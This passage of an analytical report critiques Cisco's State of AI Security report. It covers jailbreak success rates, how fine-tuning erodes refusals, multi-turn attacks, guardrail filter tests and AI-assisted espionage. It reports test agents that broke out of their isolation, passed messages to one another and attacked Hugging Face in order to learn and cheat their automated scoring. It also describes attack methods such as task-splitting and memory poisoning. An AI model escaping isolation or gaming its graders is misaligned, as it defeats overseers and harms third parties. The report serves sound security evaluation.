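
Some accounts of the test were wrong. Fortune (2025) described the 50 requests as common jailbreak prompts, but they were plain harmful requests from which the program built its own jailbreaks. A security assessment by the State of Tennessee lists jailbreak success rates of 100% for R1, 14% for GPT-4o and 36% for Google Gemini. The last two figures appear to be the rates at which the models resisted, since Adversarial Reasoning succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-4o and 64% of requests to Gemini. The assessment therefore makes GPT-4o look far safer than it was.

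Later tests confirmed that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak. In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared them with American models (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). In jailbreaking tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the DeepSeek model was also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from a user's task.

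This gap is much wider than the one Cisco found between R1 and GPT-4o. CAISI tested newer American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and relied on public jailbreak prompts, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. A program that keeps adapting its prompts might have jailbroken the American models more often.

CAISI is a US government body judging a Chinese competitor, but FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, reached a similar result on a later model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made plainly, but that three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One of the three was a jailbreak that had circulated on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. By 2026, then, DeepSeek was training its models to refuse harmful requests, but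 that training was easy to bypass. None of these tests traced the weakness to low-cost training methods.

### How fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals

A company can damage a model's safety training without meaning to. Robust Intelligence announced the study behind this part of the report while it was still independent of Cisco. Its researchers compared Llama-2-7B with three AdaptLLM models, which Microsoft researchers had made by fine-tuning it on biomedical, financial and legal texts. They gave each model 250 prompts from a published jailbreaking benchmark and scored the replies from 0 to 4 on three criteria. Cisco gives the underlying results on its blog:

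| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Average understanding | 3.93 | 3.78–3.80 |
| Average compliance | 0.54 | 1.66–1.73 |
| Average harmfulness | 0.10 | 1.05–1.10 |
| Replies scoring above 1 for harmfulness | 1.6% | 26.4–27.6% |

The report gives only two ratios: the fine-tuned models were over 3 times as susceptible to jailbreaks and over 22 times as likely to give harmful answers. The first compares average compliance scores (1.66 to 0.54), not successful jailbreaks.

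The second is an odds ratio. One fine-tuned model gave 66 harmful replies and 184 others, while the original gave 4 and 246. Dividing 66/184 by 4/246 gives about 22. The share of harmful replies was 26.4% for the fine-tuned model and 1.6% for the original, so the fine-tuned model was 16.5 times as likely, in the ordinary sense, to give a harmful reply.

Even the smaller multiple is uncertain, because it depends on four harmful replies from the original model. The Wilson interval for 4 out of 250 runs from 0.6% to 4.0%. If the fine-tuned rate was 27%, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 7 to 43. A ratio also doesn't show how common harmful answers are, since a rise from 0.01% to 0.22% would also be 22-fold. The increase of about 25 percentage points is more informative, and large enough to worry any company that fine-tunes a model.

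Cisco offers a hypothesis for why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Safety training may leave harmful knowledge in the model and only make harmful answers less likely. Fine-tuning then changes the same weights to favor new knowledge, with no guarantee that the model will still tend to refuse harmful requests.

The researchers tested one original model and one way of training it further, so their figures may not apply to other models or methods. Two studies from 2025 help here:

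- *Multitask-Bench* (2025) compares different kinds of fine-tuning and finds the greatest loss of safety after training for code generation and translation. Its researchers also built a safety dataset that lowered attack success across tasks without making the model less helpful.
- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup produced surprisingly different safety results. This is another reason not to rely on a single ratio.

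Cisco's call for a separate layer of protection is reasonable here, but its researchers did not test one. The results with the safety dataset suggest that better training can also repair some of the damage.

### Single prompts and longer conversations

By 2026 Cisco's researchers were warning companies not to choose models by how often single-prompt attacks succeed. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, playing a role or splitting the task into parts.

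| Model | ASR, single prompts | ASR, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

On single prompts, GPT-5.4 looks almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5, but in longer conversations attacks on it succeeded more than twice as often. The success rates in the 2025 report also don't cover longer conversations, because TAP and Adversarial Reasoning send each prompt to the target as a separate request, even though they adapt their prompts from one attempt to the next. Turning reasoning on halved Grok's multi-turn attack success rate, which fits poorly with Cisco's earlier suspicion of reasoning methods.

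The result for Nova 2 Lite is odd, because an attacker with several turns could open with a single prompt that works. The likely reason is that the two tests used different material and counted successes differently. The multi-turn rate counts individual attacks, and there were almost five per conversation. The extra turns therefore may not explain all of GPT-5.4's ninefold increase. Conley and Chang describe their study as comparative rather than causal and warn that they deliberately included prompts with high success rates.

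Cisco also runs a public leaderboard based on both kinds of attack. When it launched, Swanda and Antone wrote that some models resisted more than 85% of attacks. In late May 2026, Anthropic's models held eight of the top ten places, according to The Deep View's *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*.

FAR.AI tested newer models that July and measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

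Conley and Chang reached much the same conclusion as the 2025 report, that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). They tested models without the system prompts and content filters of finished products, so they did not measure how much outside protection would help. FAR.AI offers some support for the conclusion, because it credits the strongest safeguards to more than a year of investment in layered defenses. But the model developers built those defenses themselves, so FAR.AI's results do not show that their customers need to buy another layer from a company like Cisco.

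## The report's forecasts, policy survey, advice and reception

Besides attacks on AI models, Cisco looked at how criminals and governments use AI as a tool. In the report's Japanese edition, Cisco wrote that AI had not greatly improved attackers' methods in 2024, and that it had not seen anyone use new AI capabilities on a large scale.

### How attackers used AI in 2024

Most of Cisco's evidence concerns social engineering. LLMs can write natural-sounding phishing messages tailored to the recipient, which email filters are more likely to let through. In Cisco's most serious case, the criminal group Scattered Spider cloned executives' voices from company videos and social media, then used the fake voices to get employees to approve security changes and network access. Other criminals used AI to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency companies.

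Attackers also used chatbots for routine tasks, such as gathering public information about a target, translating propaganda and fixing code. Cisco knew of no attacker who had used advanced AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities in a real operation, although researchers had shown in a test that an LLM could exploit published ones.

The evidence on chatbots for criminals, such as DarkGPT, is weaker. Cisco lists their advertised features, including disguising malicious code and checking stolen card numbers, but doesn't say whether they work. In a slide presentation, Cisco (2025) called paid AI services for criminals "largely scams." Channel Post MEA, a trade publication, also reported that many of these tools exist to cheat other criminals. People who read only the State of AI Security report would probably overestimate these chatbots.

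Two of Cisco's broader statements are hard to check. Cisco writes that sophisticated social engineering attacks have surged but gives no count. It also rates most AI threats as individually low to moderate risk without explaining the scale or publishing the ratings.

Cisco's main judgment about 2024 agrees with Google's account. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that, within the previous year, attackers had gone beyond using AI "just for productivity gains" and were deploying malware that uses AI to change its behavior while it runs. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Cisco had drawn on an earlier Google analysis.

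### The forecast about AI agents

Cisco expected AI agents to change this. It warned that attackers might run multi-stage attacks by chaining actions that each look harmless. It also described a scenario it called theoretical, in which AI automates most of an attack, from studying the target and writing phishing messages to finding zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) and moving through the victim's network.

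Cisco also counted at least 14 kinds of threat to companies' own AI agents, including memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in the memory an agent keeps between tasks. If a rental agency's agent was tricked into saving an attacker's bank account as a landlord's, for example, it might send the attacker rent weeks later.

Attackers were chaining harmless-looking tasks within about six months of the report. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It worked as follows:

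1. Human operators picked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.
2. They told Claude, Anthropic's model, that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses.
3. Their software split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and assigned them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each job looked legitimate by itself.
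4. Claude searched for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person reviewed its findings before it went further.
5. Claude then collected passwords, moved to other systems and sorted the data it found by its value as intelligence. A person decided what to steal.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator worked for two to ten minutes.

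Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. They relied mostly on standard open-source tools, and Anthropic mentions no zero-days or faked voices. The campaign therefore matches Cisco's warning about chained tasks better than its more ambitious scenario.

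This account depends on Anthropic's own statements. The company names no victims and publishes no addresses or files that other investigators could check. Admitting that its own model carried out the attack is awkward for Anthropic, but it also promotes Claude's capabilities, and the company goes on to recommend AI for defense.

Further evidence came in 2026:

- Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker the company had found with a zero-day exploit that it believes was the work of AI. Google says that it may have prevented a wide-scale attack.
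- In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move toward "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Google drew partly on investigations of break-ins at other organizations, so it was not relying only on what it could see in its own chatbot.
- Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that what distinguishes the most dangerous users is no longer technical skill but how well they coordinate AI systems.
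- Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the period from December 2025 to August 2026. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, its cases include espionage against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face differed because no human attacker directed it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI was testing its agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could cheat.

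Cisco had listed harmful and unauthorized actions among the threats from agents, but described them as actions a person gets an agent to take. The agents' message board also depended on a conventional weakness. OpenAI let the agents install software from a shared repository that did not keep its users' activity separate, and they left messages there.

Cisco's own assessment changed as well. In its announcement of the second edition, Cisco (2026) wrote that AI exploits once confined to research labs "have materialized," and pointed to reports from the second half of 2025. In its notice for an April 2026 webinar, Cisco said attackers were using AI "to automate the majority of the cyberattack chain." Cisco presented this as a general practice, although Anthropic had described it five months earlier as the first documented case of its kind.

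The second edition also covers weaknesses in companies' own agents. Morris (2026), in *Security in 2026*, summarizes research on more than 30,000 "skills," small extensions that give agents new abilities. Over a quarter had at least one vulnerability. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cisco Warns of ‘Connective Tissue’ Risks* (2026) reports a new forecast that attackers might compromise a major model repository and send poisoned updates to thousands of companies at once.

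### The policy survey

According to Cisco, legislators in 45 US states introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2024, and 113 became law. Cisco links to BSA, a trade association of software companies, for the count. The total is a poor measure of how strict the laws are, because it counts a narrow disclosure rule the same as Colorado's broad law on high-risk AI.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets strict rules for high-risk systems. Cisco says violations can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide revenue. That maximum applies to the banned uses, while the limit for most other violations is 3%. Most of the rules take effect in stages.

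For 2025, Cisco predicted that governments would put more emphasis on security and innovation and less on the social harms that had dominated the debate on AI safety. By the time the report came out in March, much of its evidence had already happened:

- President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI.
- Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- The European Commission had dropped a planned law on liability for damage caused by AI.

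Cisco also says that the United States and Britain refused to sign a safety declaration at a summit in Paris. The text was a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, so the refusal is weaker evidence of a turn away from safety than Cisco suggests.

The prediction was right about the general direction of policy in 2025. When Cisco announced the report's second edition, it said that the American administration had moved away from stricter safety rules and that there was broad agreement in the EU on simplifying regulation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The prediction fits the US states less well, since California passed a law in September 2025 that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

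### The six recommendations

Cisco's advice to companies takes up one page:

1. Manage risk throughout an AI system's life, from the choice of outside models and data to deployment.
2. Keep using established security practices, such as access control and data loss prevention.
3. Apply published standards for AI security, including NIST's risk management framework, OWASP's list of the ten main LLM vulnerabilities and ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI.
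4. Decide how much AI risk the organization will accept, and make sure everyone involved knows.
5. Give priority to the systems that attackers are known to target.
6. Teach employees which uses of AI are allowed, so that they don't leak confidential data.

This is sensible advice, and the second item alone would have protected most of the Ray users whose clusters were hijacked. But it is very general. Cisco doesn't estimate what the measures cost or say which ones a small company should take first. None of the six measures deals specifically with agents, although agents are the main subject of Cisco's forecast. A company deciding which tools to let an agent use would have to turn to the OWASP guide that Cisco mentions elsewhere in the report.

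### The case for separate guardrails

Cisco bases its call for a separate guardrail on the research into jailbreaks and fine-tuning. The six items do not include advice to buy one.

The point about fine-tuning is sound, because training the main model further doesn't change a separate filter. The point about jailbreaks is less certain, because many filters are language models too, and an attacker can look for a prompt that gets past both the model and the filter.

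Mehrotra and colleagues tested this with TAP, their automated jailbreaking program. They put Llama Guard, a filter based on Llama 2 7B, between the attacker and each target model. The filter checked every prompt together with the model's reply and replaced the reply with a refusal if it classified the exchange as unsafe. The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests for which TAP and the older PAIR method each succeeded.

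| Target | TAP, no filter | TAP, with filter | TAP's average queries, without and with filter | PAIR, no filter | PAIR, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 84% | 28.8 / 27.2 | 60% | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 80% | 22.5 / 33.9 | 44% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 96% | 16.2 / 50.0 | 78% | 76% |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 78% | 16.2 / 28.1 | 86% | 48% |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 90% | 12.4 / 15.0 | 81% | 68% |
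| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 44% | 116.2 / 107.9 | 24% | 48% |

Across all nine models in the study, TAP's average success rate fell only from about 78% to 73%. Small differences in the table mean little. A filter that only withholds answers shouldn't make a model easier to jailbreak, so the increases for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus probably come from chance or from differences between runs. The drop for GPT-4 is just three requests out of 50, but PaLM-2's drop of ten requests is harder to explain by chance.

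Cisco's report gives results for unprotected models but leaves out the results with the filter, which are more relevant to a company deciding whether to buy one.

A filter can still be useful if it makes attacks slower or more expensive. With Llama Guard in place, TAP needed three times as many queries to attack GPT-4o, and PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo halved. An automated program can still send fifty queries very cheaply, but a company that watches for repeated attempts has more chances to notice a longer attack.

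Newer filters have done much better than Llama Guard. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that filters trained to block jailbreak prompts had cut the prompts' success rate against one of its models from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by about 24%. But like FAR.AI's results, this one concerns defenses that a developer built for its own models.

Monitoring can also catch an attack too late. Anthropic's systems eventually detected the espionage campaign because the activity went on for so long, but by then the attackers had broken into several organizations.

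The evidence therefore supports using some protection outside the model, but the benefit depends heavily on the filter. A buyer would need to see results from tests of the particular product against an attacker who knows about the filter and keeps adapting to it.

### Press coverage and the 13% figure

Some of the coverage of the report was Cisco's own publicity, so three of the articles count as a single source, Cisco. Security MEA's article and Techitup Middle East's *Cisco Shares State of AI Security Report 2025 Ahead of GISEC* (2025), both published shortly before a security trade fair in Dubai in May 2025, begin with the same sentence. GulfTech News called Cisco "the global leader in networking and security," which is how a company describes itself in a press release.

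Other security companies also summarized the report. Adversa AI's *Cisco The state of AI Security 2025 Annual report* presents ten lessons that every security chief "should tape to the wall today." Like Cisco, Adversa AI works in AI security, so it benefits when companies worry about the subject.

Trade journalists' articles about the second edition mostly repeat Cisco's findings. IT Brew, for example, relied on an interview with Amy Chang, one of the report's lead contributors. The independent tests by CAISI and FAR.AI are more useful for judging Cisco's work, although they examined DeepSeek's models and not the report.

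A claim that combines figures from two surveys has changed as others repeated it. McKinsey surveyed 1,363 organizations in early 2024 and found that 72% had adopted AI. Cisco's own AI Readiness Index, a survey of 7,985 senior leaders, found that 13% of business leaders felt ready to make full use of it.

The surveys asked different people different questions, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the share of companies that use AI without being ready for it. The 13% doesn't measure security either, because a company might be unready to make full use of AI for lack of trained staff, good data or computing power.

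Adversa AI presented the two figures as a "gap" and wrote that attackers were rushing to exploit it. ACG Research's *Securing the AI Frontier*, the web page for a podcast, went further and said that only 13% of companies felt "prepared to secure" AI. The episode's guest was Anand Raghavan, Cisco's vice president of AI products. The new wording turned a figure about general readiness into an argument for the kind of product Cisco sells.

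The 2026 edition used a better pair of figures from Cisco's own survey, in which 83% of organizations had planned to deploy AI agents and 29% felt ready to use them securely. These answers concern security, but they measure companies' confidence rather than how well protected they were.
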